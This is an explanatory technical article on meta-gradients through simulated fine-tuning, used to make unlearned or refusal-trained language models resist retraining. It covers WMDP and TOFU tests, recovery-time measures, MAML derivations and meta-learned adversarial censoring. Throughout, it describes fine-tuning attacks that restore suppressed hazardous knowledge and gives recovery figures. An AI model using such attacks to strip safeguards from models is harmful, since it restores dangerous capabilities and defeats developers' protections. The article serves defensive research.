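# Meta-gradients through simulated fine-tuning: measuring and changing how easily a model can be retrained

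## Suppressed, removed and relearnable behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer who finds that a model will explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen can train it further until it stops, but a few more steps of training often bring the explanation back. Meta-gradients through simulated fine-tuning are one response to this problem. The developer runs a short imitation of the later training on a copy of the model and measures how much of the unwanted behaviour has returned. The developer then computes the meta-gradient, which is the gradient of that measurement with respect to the original weights and shows how to change them so that less of the behaviour returns. Researchers have used several different definitions of when a behaviour is gone, so judging whether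 this works requires some care about which one is meant.

### Training a behaviour out, and back in

In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that records how badly the model predicts the next word in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller dataset that someone has picked for a purpose. Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests in which declining counts as the right answer. Unlearning goes after the knowledge itself. The developer assembles a forget set, which represents the behaviour to remove, and a retain set, which represents the abilities to keep, and looks for weights that do badly on the first while changing little on the second. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, write the aim as

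$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_F(\theta)\;-\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x),\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights, $\mathcal{L}_F$ grows as the forget-set text becomes less probable, $D_R$ is the retain set, and KL is a divergence that equals zero when the old and new output probabilities agree. The constant $\gamma$ sets the penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. The formula evaluates the model at its current weights and does not account for further training.

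Yet anyone who has a copy of the weights can train them further. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) bases its threat model on the assumption that weights eventually become generally accessible, through open release or leaks such as that of Meta's Llama. A user can then remove an output filter by deleting a few lines of code. Refusal training is harder to remove, but fine-tuning can undo it, and fine-tuning takes far less hardware than pretraining. The attacker chooses the data, the optimiser and the number of attempts, and the developer cannot respond after release.

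Much of the testing uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The benchmark supplies documents on these subjects as forget sets, and experimenters commonly use Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. With another benchmark, TOFU, experimenters fine-tune a model on biographies of invented authors and then try to remove some of them. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) class WMDP as a test of unlearning, which targets a concept or capability, and TOFU as a test of untraining, which undoes the influence of particular examples. The obvious standard of success for TOFU is a model that never saw the biographies. WMDP usually lacks such a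 model, because nobody knows exactly which pretraining documents taught the model about virology.

### Three senses of "gone"

A behaviour is absent in the weakest sense when the model does not show it. For example, a chat model may decline to write a phishing email but still write it when given a cleverly worded prompt. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes this output suppression from removal, which aims to eliminate the targeted data's influence on the weights, and warns that conflating the two causes confusion about what a method can achieve. The survey *SoK* (2025) classifies published unlearning methods by the same distinction. It argues for suppression on practical grounds, because true removal often requires modifying all the parameters, which scales badly and may harm the model, and because it is hard to guarantee that removal is complete.

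In a stronger sense, a behaviour is removed only if the weights hold no usable trace of it. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, made a small network with no such trace for comparison. They trained it on the same opening phrases as a network that had memorised secrets, but drew a new continuation for each phrase at every pass, so there was never a fixed string to store.

In the remaining sense, later training restores the behaviour only slowly. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a method for this that copies a model with a suppressed behaviour, damages the copy's weights with noise, and trains the copy to imitate the original. Relearning was slower when the damage was heavier. For a language the model was supposed to lose, a mixing coefficient (the share of the perturbation) of 0.2 was enough to help noticeably, while for arithmetic it had to be at least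 0.55. Heavier damage also took more training to repair.

Whether a model retains any trace of a behaviour is separate from how quickly it can relearn that behaviour. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, construct a model that holds no information about the target and regains it in one gradient step. More commonly, attempts to remove a behaviour fail because they change the model's outputs and little else.

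### Two results from 2026

Rupa and Andy's main test network has four layers and 810,496 parameters. They trained it until it completed an injected secret with probability 1.000, then traced the completion to one of its 32 attention heads. Editing only that head changed 0.76% of the parameters and cut the probability of the secret to about one in 8,000, so the secret appeared to be gone by any test of outputs.

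They then ran gradient descent on the secret itself and counted the steps until its probability passed 0.90. None of the edits made the secret hard to restore. It took one step after an edit to the value matrix (one of the matrices inside an attention head), two after an edit to the embedding, and three after edits to the feed-forward block. The unedited network, which could recite the secret from the start, took two steps, so a difference of a step or so between edits means little.

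Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret which returns in one step was never removed, but the step counts do not establish this. The attacker's data contained the secret, and a network that had never held it might also learn one short string quickly. The direct relearning test did not include such a network as a control. Their probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, gives better evidence. It was tested on memorised sequences that were absent from its own training data. In a version of the network with nine secrets, a published weight-editing method cut recall from 0.978 to below 0.0001 but left the probe's accuracy at 1.000. However, the probe detects only that a sequence has been memorised and does not read out the secret, so it does not measure how much an attacker would recover.

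*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether supposedly removed facts are still in a model's weights. An attacker fine-tunes the model on some of these facts, then tests it on others that can't be guessed from the first group. Any improvement on the held-back facts must come from information already in the weights. Against the unlearning methods of that time, the attack recovered 88% of the model's accuracy before unlearning on knowledge from pretraining.

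The result from McKinney and colleagues concerns a full-sized model and a more careful unlearning method. Ordinary unlearning takes many small steps and checks each against a small batch of retain data. McKinney and colleagues instead estimate a matrix $G$, the Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of a loss), which describes how strongly the outputs on the whole retain set react to each direction of change in the weights. Their update is

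$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_F(\theta)$$

with step size $\eta$. Multiplying by the inverse of $G$ shrinks movement in directions that matter to the retained outputs and allows more of it elsewhere. The full matrix would have as many rows as the model has parameters, so they use a compact approximation. Eight such steps, four on biology and four on cybersecurity, took the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr from 64.3% to 30.1% on the biology questions of WMDP. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, slipped only from 58.4% to 57.2%.

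Then they fine-tuned the result for 200 steps with eight sequences per step, and nearly all of the biology score came back. For two older unlearning methods in the same test, training on Wikitext was enough to bring it back. Two hundred steps on encyclopaedia articles can hardly have taught a model virology, so the knowledge must have survived in some form. The Gauss-Newton version resisted Wikitext training best, but training on related documents, including harmless biology papers, undid the unlearning. McKinney and colleagues say that the method does not protect open weights. They also saved the change in weights that unlearning had produced, and adding it again after fine-tuning restored part of the suppression. This could help a company that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights private, though it doesn't stop an attacker who has the weights.

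### Measuring malleability

Malleability is how little further training a model needs to acquire or regain a given behaviour. It is well defined only for a stated fine-tuning procedure. For example, Rupa and Andy's edited network regained its secret in one to three steps of training on the secret, but when they trained it on background text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 for all fifty steps.

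The most direct measure is recovery time. Rosati and colleagues define it for an attack protocol $\mathcal{A}$, which fixes the trainable parameters, the optimiser, the step sizes and any random sampling:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})=\inf\{t:\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}_{D_f}(\theta_t)]\le\epsilon\}$$

Relearning time is the first update $t$ at which the expected loss on the attacker's data $D_f$ falls to a threshold $\epsilon$. If the attacker can choose among several protocols, it is the time for the fastest one. The measure counts an update on eight examples the same as an update on eight thousand, and it leaves out any resources the attacker used in preparation. A model that starts nearer the threshold also crosses it sooner, even if it learns no faster. A low loss on the attack data may also reflect memorised answers rather than a broader capability.

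Many experiments give the attacker a fixed amount of fine-tuning and report the model's accuracy at the end. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, removed one genetics topic from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and gave an attacker five passes over neighbouring biology topics. Accuracy on the removed topic was then 0.383 with their method and 0.506 with the best competing method. Such figures are easy to compare, but they don't show whether a model would recover on the sixth pass or never. Some papers report the gain in accuracy during the attack, which can mislead when the starting points differ. A model that climbs from 40% to 60% gains less than one that climbs from 25% to 50%, but ends with higher accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses this by attacking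 a checkpoint from every epoch of unlearning and comparing only checkpoints that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack.

The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same runs. Rosati and colleagues trained two 6.9-billion-parameter models on WMDP biology questions, one from ordinary pretraining and one whose makers had filtered hazardous biology out of the data. The unfiltered model took a median of 125 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions and the filtered one 150, which looks like a small difference. After 293 updates, accuracy on held-out questions was 60.0% against 45.3%, which looks like a large one. (Both gaps narrow if one rescales the filtered model's weights in a way that leaves its outputs alone.)

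Henderson and colleagues proposed a third measure alongside their own defence, meta-learned adversarial censoring. It asks what the released model gives an attacker that a network with random weights would not:

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\big)$$

$D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ examples of the harmful task, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fine-tuning procedures the attacker can search, $\mathcal{M}$ is the performance after fine-tuning, and $\theta^{r}$ is a randomly initialised model. Averaging over several values of $n$ gives the few-shot improvement. If it is zero or below, the attacker gains no advantage over starting from a randomly initialised model. A companion measure, for when data is plentiful, compares the compute needed to reach a fixed performance.

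The random baseline makes this measure hard to use on both easy and hard tasks. In the biographies Henderson and colleagues worked with, a random network learned to identify a person's gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so there was almost no improvement left to block until they replaced every pronoun with "they". On a hard task such as answering biology questions, a random network starts without knowing English, so any model that still knows English will probably learn faster, whether or not its knowledge of biology has been removed. A fairer reference is a model retrained without the forget set, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) adopts as its ideal. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses such a reference on TOFU. Models unlearned with its method relearned the biographies more slowly than those unlearned with several older methods, but resisted relearning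 less well than the retrained model. For knowledge from pretraining, though, creating that reference requires another pretraining run.

The maximum over $\mathcal{F}$ also depends on how thorough the search is. Henderson and colleagues allowed a generous 50 trials per attack, but a procedure outside the set could still do better. Recovery times and results at fixed budgets have the same limit, since they show only that a model is slow to retrain under the attacks someone tried.

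### General ability

A network of random numbers has a few-shot improvement of exactly zero, so overwriting a model with noise would count as perfect resistance. Each of these measures therefore needs to be paired with a test of general ability. Milder damage of this kind does occur. Rupa and Andy applied gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget text, to the small open model Pythia-70M. Recall of the memorised passages collapsed, but perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, went from 191 to 10,198 on other text.

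McKinney and colleagues check for this with MMLU and with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades written answers out of ten. For the same reason, the *TamperBench* framework (Hossain, 2026) scores both safety and usefulness for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering.

Broad tests can still miss damage close to the target. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore also test the model on documents it is supposed to retain from the same field as the forget set. They applied this test to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. Perplexity did not change on Wikitext but rose about a hundredfold on the biology and cybersecurity text to be retained.

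## How to differentiate through a simulated fine-tuning run

Recovery time and few-shot improvement both describe a model after fine-tuning, so a developer who wants to change them needs a meta-gradient. The method for computing one comes from meta-learning, which is usually used to make models learn new tasks faster.

### Learning faster and learning slower

The best-known version is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. They looked for starting weights from which a network would do well on a new task after one or a few gradient steps on a handful of examples. Training runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the network takes a step of size $\eta$ on a few examples of some task:

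$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\theta)$$

The outer loop measures the copy's loss on fresh examples of the same task and adjusts the original weights, with a step size $\beta$ of its own, to lower that loss:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta')$$

The second formula evaluates the loss at $\theta'$ but takes the gradient with respect to $\theta$, which makes it a meta-gradient.

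Fitting sine waves of random height and shift from a few points shows why the ordinary gradient can't do the same job. As Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) point out in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, the waves cancel when averaged over all shifts, so a network trained on all the tasks together does best by outputting zero everywhere. A network trained with MAML also outputs roughly zero at the start. But when they trained it for 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, it fitted the whole curve closely. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same outputs but differ greatly in how fast they learn.

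A defender wants the slow kind. Write $\mathcal{L}_h$ for the loss on the harmful data, $\mathcal{L}_r$ for the loss on the retain set, and $\theta_K$ for the weights after $K$ steps of a simulated attack. Reversing the sign of the outer loss gives

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_K)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the defence. The inner loop still lowers the harmful loss, as an attacker would, while the outer loop now raises whatever harmful loss remains at the end. Henderson and colleagues built meta-learned adversarial censoring on this reversal. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the contrast in terms of distance: MAML looks for a start close to the optimum of many tasks, and a defender looks for one far from the optimum of many attackers.

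The reversed problem is harder in two ways. First, the usual loss for text cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so an outer loop that only raises it can do so indefinitely. Second, someone who uses MAML can fine-tune with the same optimiser and step size as in the inner loop, but an attacker can choose any others. Finn and colleagues found that a network trained to do well after one step kept improving over further steps, but this gives no reason to expect that a model which resists one step will also resist a hundred.

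### The gradient of a K-step run

Suppose the simulated attack consists of $K$ steps of plain gradient descent, $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\theta_k)$, starting from $\theta_0$. Now change $\theta_k$ by a tiny amount $\delta$. The next weights shift by $\delta$ as well, but the gradient at the new position is also slightly different. It changes by $H_k\delta$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the inner loss at $\theta_k$. Altogether the next weights change by $(I-\eta H_k)\delta$, with $I$ the identity matrix. The chain rule multiplies these factors over the whole run, and since Hessians are symmetric the result is

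$$\nabla_{\theta_0}\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta_K)=(I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\;\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta_K)$$

Nichol and colleagues derive the same product. A computer evaluates it from right to left:

1. Run the $K$ steps on a copy of the model and store the weights at each step.
2. Compute the outer gradient at the final weights and call it $v$.
3. For $k=K-1$ down to $0$, replace $v$ by $v-\eta H_k v$.
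4. Update the original weights with the resulting $v$ and throw the copy away.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H_k$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, too many to write out. Step 3 needs only the product $H_kv$, which equals the gradient of the single number $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\theta_k)\cdot v$ with $v$ held fixed. Standard software computes this product using as much compute as a few ordinary gradients.

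Each factor describes how one update changes a small difference in the weights. If the inner loss has curvature 5 in some direction and the step size is 0.1, the factor is $1-0.5=0.5$, so each update halves a difference in that direction. After ten such updates only about a thousandth of it remains, and the starting point hardly affects the result. If the curvature is $-5$, as on the top of a ridge, the factor is 1.5 and ten updates enlarge the difference about 58 times. The meta-gradient is therefore small in directions where the attack shrinks differences in the starting weights and large in directions where it amplifies them.

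Products like this can become extremely large. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) computed exact gradients through whole training runs to choose training data and learning rates. For standard training procedures, these gradients were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation. The paper's remedy was to redesign the training procedure so that its result varies more smoothly with the quantities being tuned. A defender can redesign the simulated attack in the same way, but the real attacker will not use the smoother procedure, so the simulation will represent the real attack less accurately.

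Attackers usually fine-tune with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to rescale each step. The same derivation applies, except that the differences now pass through the averages as well as the weights, and the computer has to store both.

### What a single step reveals

With $K=1$ one can see what the outer loop is aiming at. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the harmful loss at the starting weights and $H_h$ its Hessian. After one harmful step the harmful loss is

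$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta-\eta g_h)\approx\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)-\eta\,\lVert g_h\rVert^2+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_h^{\top}H_h\,g_h$$

To keep this high, a defender can raise the first term, as ordinary unlearning does. The defender can also reduce the second term, which is the attacker's progress, by shrinking the harmful gradient.

These two aims conflict. If the model gives the next harmful word a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to the model's score for that word has size $1-p$. Unlearning that takes $p$ from 0.9 to 0.001 increases the size of this derivative from 0.1 to 0.999. So the more a developer suppresses a word, the more strongly training on that word pushes its score back up. To shrink $g_h$ while keeping $p$ low, the outer loop has to make the score change less when the weights move along the gradient.

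The third term can also keep the loss high. If the curvature along the harmful gradient is large enough, the attacker's step overshoots the minimum. An attacker can avoid this by taking a smaller step.

Under a self-destruction defence, the outer loop looks at the benign loss $\mathcal{L}_b$ after the same harmful step:

$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta-\eta g_h)\approx\mathcal{L}_b(\theta)-\eta\,(g_b\cdot g_h)$$

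Here $g_b$ is the benign gradient. The harmful step damages the benign ability if $g_b\cdot g_h$ is negative, meaning the two gradients point in opposing directions. This damage grows with the length of $g_h$, but slowing the attacker down requires a short $g_h$, so a defence that aims for both effects has to trade one against the other.

### A model with two parameters

The smallest example that shows all this has two weights, $a$ and $b$. The output is their product $ab$, the attacker wants it to equal 1, and the harmful loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. The attacker's step size is 0.1.

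The defender starts from a model with $a=0$. Its output is 0 whatever $b$ is, so testing the outputs can't distinguish one value of $b$ from another. The ordinary gradient also provides no direction for changing $b$, because its component on $b$ is $(ab-1)a$, which is zero. The second derivative along $b$ is $a^2$, which is also zero.

The two models respond differently to the attack. At $a=0$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $(ab-1)b=-b$, so $b$ determines how fast $a$ moves. With $b=2$, the first update takes $a$ to 0.2 and the output to 0.4, and the second takes the output to 0.64. With $b=0.1$, the first update takes the output only to 0.001. The output reaches 0.45 after 30 updates and passes 0.5 on the 31st. If recovery means an output of at least 0.5, the model with $b=2$ recovers in 2 updates and the model with $b=0.1$ takes 31, although they behaved identically before the attack.

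The one-step meta-gradient already captures the effect of $b$. After one update from $a=0$, the output is $0.1\,b^2$, so the loss is $\tfrac12(0.1\,b^2-1)^2$. Its derivative with respect to $b$ is $0.2\,b\,(0.1\,b^2-1)$, which is $-0.24$ at $b=2$. Raising $b$ would lower the loss after the attack, so the defender lowers $b$.

The general formula gives the same number and shows where it comes from. At $a=0$, $b=2$ the single factor and the outer gradient at the attacked weights $(0.2,\,2)$ are

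$$I-\eta H_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.1\\0.1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta_1)=\begin{pmatrix}-1.2\\-0.12\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row of the product is $0.1\times(-1.2)+1\times(-0.12)=-0.24$. Half of this comes from the off-diagonal entry of the matrix, which is nonzero because a larger $b$ makes the attacker's step on $a$ longer. The other half is the outer gradient on $b$, which is no longer zero because the attack has moved $a$ away from zero. The first row gives $-0.732$ for $a$. If the defender followed that component too, $a$ would go below zero and the output would change. A retain loss that keeps the output at 0 prevents this and still lets $b$ change.

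The example also shows that measured resistance depends heavily on the step size. A model with $b=0.1$ needs 31 updates at a step size of 0.1, but only 4 at a step size of 1. If the defender starts from $b=5$, the derivative is $+1.5$, so following the meta-gradient makes $b$ even larger. At $b=5$, the simulated harmful step overshoots, taking the output to 2.5 and raising the loss from 0.5 to 1.125, which looks like excellent resistance. But an attacker with a step size of 0.01 gets the output past 0.5 in 3 updates.

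### What the exact calculation costs

Full unrolling, the exact procedure described above, requires storing the model's state at every inner step. For plain gradient descent on a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, this takes 14 gigabytes per step, or about 900 gigabytes for 64 steps. Adam's two averages, stored at 32 bits, add 56 gigabytes per step and bring the total to roughly 4.5 terabytes.

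The activations, the intermediate values that a network computes between its input and output, usually take up even more memory. A naive implementation stores them for every step. The usual solution is checkpointing, which keeps only the weights and optimiser state from each step and recomputes the activations one step at a time while working backwards through the run. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, used checkpointing as their baseline and found that standard libraries still use more memory than necessary to compute the product $H_kv$. These libraries differentiate backwards through a backward pass and have to store the activations of both. Differentiating forwards through the gradient calculation, in the direction $v$, gives the same product without storing the second set. This change cut the working memory by about three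 quarters in 80% of the configurations they tried, on transformers of 57 to 306 million parameters, and shortened each outer step by a median of 12%.

The memory for stored weights and optimiser states, which their figures leave out, still grows with every inner step. Engstrom and colleagues reduce it with an algorithm that saves only a few states spread over the run and recomputes the others when needed by repeating the training from the nearest earlier saved state. If the algorithm splits the run in two at each level, a run of 64 steps needs storage for about a dozen states and must be carried out seven times instead of once. The result is still exact, provided every repetition uses the same data in the same order.

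Even so, language models need a lot of memory. Kemaev and colleagues report that for models with about a billion parameters or more, the standard implementation would have needed more than ten times the memory of any device they had. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) computed an exact meta-gradient for a Llama model with one billion parameters, but they used only one inner step, and a batch of sixteen examples nearly filled an 80-gigabyte GPU.

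Zhang and colleagues aimed to make one gradient step on a passage as useful to the model as having the passage in its prompt. On reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD dataset, accuracy after such a step rose from 47.3% to 58.6%. They then restricted the outer loop to rank-one changes, in which the update to each weight matrix is the product of one column and one row. Accuracy was 59.4%, the same within the margin of error. At least in this case, a rank-one change to the starting weights was enough to make fine-tuning work better, and it takes far less memory to train. The gradients were so noisy that the researchers had to clip them aggressively.

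### Leaving the run out of the gradient

The approximation that needs the least computation stops after step 2 of the procedure. It runs the simulated attack, computes the outer gradient at the attacked weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In the formula, this replaces every factor $I-\eta H_k$ with the identity. It needs no Hessian products and stores only the original and attacked weights.

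A first-order method therefore computes how to change the attacked weights to raise the harmful loss, and assumes that the same change to the starting weights will have the same effect. It does not differentiate through the run, so it leaves out how different starting weights would change the attack itself.

The straight-through estimator is another way to derive the same vector. It treats the attacked weights as the original weights plus a fixed displacement, so the backward pass treats the attack as adding a constant. This works even for attacks that have no derivative. Tamirisa and colleagues chose it because differentiating through an attack on a large model might not be feasible.

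In the two-parameter model, the first-order gradient on $b$ is $-0.12$, so it has the right sign and half the size. Nichol and colleagues show that the half is no accident. If the inner and outer losses come from the same task, then for small steps the exact and first-order meta-gradients are

$$g_h-2\eta H_h g_h\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_h-\eta H_h g_h$$

Both methods shrink the harmful gradient, since $2H_hg_h$ is the gradient of $\lVert g_h\rVert^2$, but the first-order method gives this effect half as much weight. It keeps that half because it takes the outer gradient at weights that the attack has already moved. The factor of one half holds only while $\eta K$ is small. With two inner steps instead of one, the exact value in the example is $-0.171$ and the first-order value is $-0.114$, or two thirds of the exact value.

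If the two losses differ, the first-order approximation can miss a parameter's effect entirely. Adding a benign task to the example, with output $a$ and target $-1$, gives a benign loss of $\tfrac12(a+1)^2$. The harmful step from $b=2$ moves $a$ to 0.2 and raises the benign loss from 0.5 to 0.72. A larger $b$ would raise it further, and the exact meta-gradient of the benign loss on $b$ is 0.12. The first-order gradient on $b$ is exactly zero because $b$ does not appear in the benign output. It affects the benign loss only by changing the attack's step, and the approximation ignores that effect. A self-destruction defence depends on such effects, so the approximation harms it more than it harms a defence that uses only the harmful loss.

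The experiments that made first-order methods popular aimed to make models learn faster. Finn and colleagues trained image classifiers to distinguish five unfamiliar classes from one example of each, and reached 48.7% accuracy with the exact meta-gradient and 48.1% without second derivatives. With five examples of each class, the figures were 63.1% and 63.2%. Dropping the second derivatives sped up the network computation by about a third. Finn and colleagues suggest that the similar accuracy may be partly because networks of this type are almost linear in small regions, so most second derivatives may be close to zero. But a network that is linear in its inputs need not be linear in its weights. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are weights from two successive layers and the output is $ab$, its mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere.

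Theoretical results are less favourable to the first-order approximation. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, prove that exact MAML can bring the gradient of its objective arbitrarily close to zero. For the first-order version, they guarantee only that the gradient gets within a distance of zero proportional to $\eta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the gradients of the different tasks disagree. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) calls this bias irreducible. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) shows why in a proof that splits the error into sampling noise, which fades as the inner loop uses more data, and the missing product of curvature and gradient, which stays the same size even with unlimited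 data.

These theorems concern a learner that minimises the same kind of loss in both loops, so they don't quantify the error in a defence, but they suggest when it will matter. If the objective were only the loss after one fixed attack, the exact and first-order gradients would normally vanish at the same weights, and the approximation would change only how training reaches them. But a defender also has a retain loss, so training settles where the gradients of the two losses cancel. An approximation that halves part of the post-attack loss's gradient moves that balance towards weights that are easier to retrain.

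### Estimating the curvature from two gradients

Between these options lies a way to keep the curvature without computing second derivatives. The product $H_kv$ says how the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$, so one can move them a little and measure the change:

$$H_k v\approx\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\theta_k+\epsilon v)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\theta_k)}{\epsilon}$$

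This requires computing two ordinary gradients, or one if the attack's gradient at $\theta_k$ is still in memory. In the two-parameter example with $\epsilon=0.01$, it gives a meta-gradient on $b$ of $-0.243$, compared with the exact value of $-0.240$.

Fallah and colleagues propose a Hessian-free version of MAML and prove that it keeps all the guarantees of the exact method. The computation per step grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They note that this is also true of the exact method for neural networks, so the practical advantage is that the software never has to differentiate through a gradient calculation.

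The difficulty is choosing $\epsilon$. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) uses finite differences for a defence with a single simulated step, and bounds the error of the estimate by a quantity proportional to $\epsilon$. A smaller $\epsilon$ tightens this bound, but when $\epsilon$ is very small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors dominate their difference. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, any change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight rounds away. For runs of several steps, the method also still needs the weights from every step.

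*Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) also avoids storing the path. It adds a penalty to the inner loss that keeps the fine-tuned weights near the start, and treats the outcome as the solution of that penalised problem. An iterative solver for linear equations can then compute the meta-gradient from the solution alone. With zero solver iterations, this reduces to the first-order approximation. But the inner loop has to get close to the solution, and a defender who simulates a short attack stops it well before that, because they want to know how far the attack gets in the time available.

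| Method | What it stores | Work beyond the attack and the outer gradient | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling with checkpointing | Weights and optimiser state at every inner step | One Hessian product per inner step | Nothing within the simulated run |
| Unrolling with repeated runs | A few states, growing with the logarithm of the run's length | The same, plus several repetitions of the run | Nothing within the simulated run |
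| First-order or straight-through | Original and attacked weights | None | All dependence of the attack on its start |
| Finite differences | Weights at every inner step | One or two ordinary gradients per inner step | Curvature finer than $\epsilon$ can resolve |
| Implicit differentiation | Original and final weights | Several Hessian products at the final weights | The effect of stopping the attack early |

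## Blocking a task: meta-learned adversarial censoring

Henderson and colleagues applied the reversed form of MAML to a language model in 2022. Their aim, which they call task blocking, is to train a model that stays good at a desired task but is no better than random weights as a starting point for fine-tuning on a harmful one. They call such a model self-destructing. Unlike a model with the self-destruction defence described earlier, a model that is self-destructing in this original sense does not break when someone misuses it.

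Random weights are a sensible target because anyone can generate them. An attacker whose copy of the model learns more slowly than a random network can start from a random network instead, so any resistance beyond that point adds no protection.

### Censoring without looking ahead

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) extends an older method. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) wanted classifiers whose decisions did not depend on attributes such as gender or race. Their network has an encoder, which turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation, and small heads that compute outputs from it. One head performs the wanted task, and another, the adversary, is trained to predict the sensitive attribute. Training alternates between improving the adversary and changing the encoder so that the adversary does worse. The objective has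 to include the wanted task, because otherwise the encoder could defeat any adversary by producing the same representation for every input.

The encoder learns to defeat the adversary it trains against, but a new adversary may do better. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, as inferred from language and location. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. They froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. Without censoring, such a classifier reached 64.5%, so the training had removed some of the information but much less than the adversary's score suggested.

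Elazar and Goldberg's attacker could not change the encoder. Someone who fine-tunes a released model can, which gives censoring another way to fail.

### The algorithm

MLAC lets the adversary fine-tune a copy of the encoder before the defender measures how well it does. The model consists of an encoder with weights $\theta$ and a head $w_d$ for the desired task. On the attacker's side there are a head $w_h$ for the harmful task and a learning rate $\alpha_h$. Each outer step goes as follows:

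1. Sample a fine-tuning procedure from a set that stands in for what real attackers might use, such as $K$ steps of Adam.
2. Run it on a copy of the encoder and the harmful head, using batches of harmful-task data and the learning rate $\alpha_h$. Keep the weights after every step.
3. Compute the harmful loss $\ell_h^k$ after each step $k$ on a separate batch, and average the $K$ values.
4. Compute the desired-task loss $\ell_d$ of the original encoder with its own head.
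5. Update $\theta$ to lower the desired loss and raise the average harmful loss.
6. Update $w_h$ and $\alpha_h$ to lower the average harmful loss, and $w_d$ to lower the desired loss.

Together these updates look for a solution of

$$\min_{\theta,\,w_d}\ \max_{w_h,\,\alpha_h}\ \Big[\ell_d(\theta,w_d)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_h^{k}(\theta,w_h,\alpha_h)\Big]$$

The inner loop enters the formula through $\ell_h^k$, the model's loss after $k$ steps from $\theta$, so step 5 needs the meta-gradient through the simulated run. With no inner steps and no calibration (a correction, described below, to the harmful loss), the method is the same as adversarial censoring.

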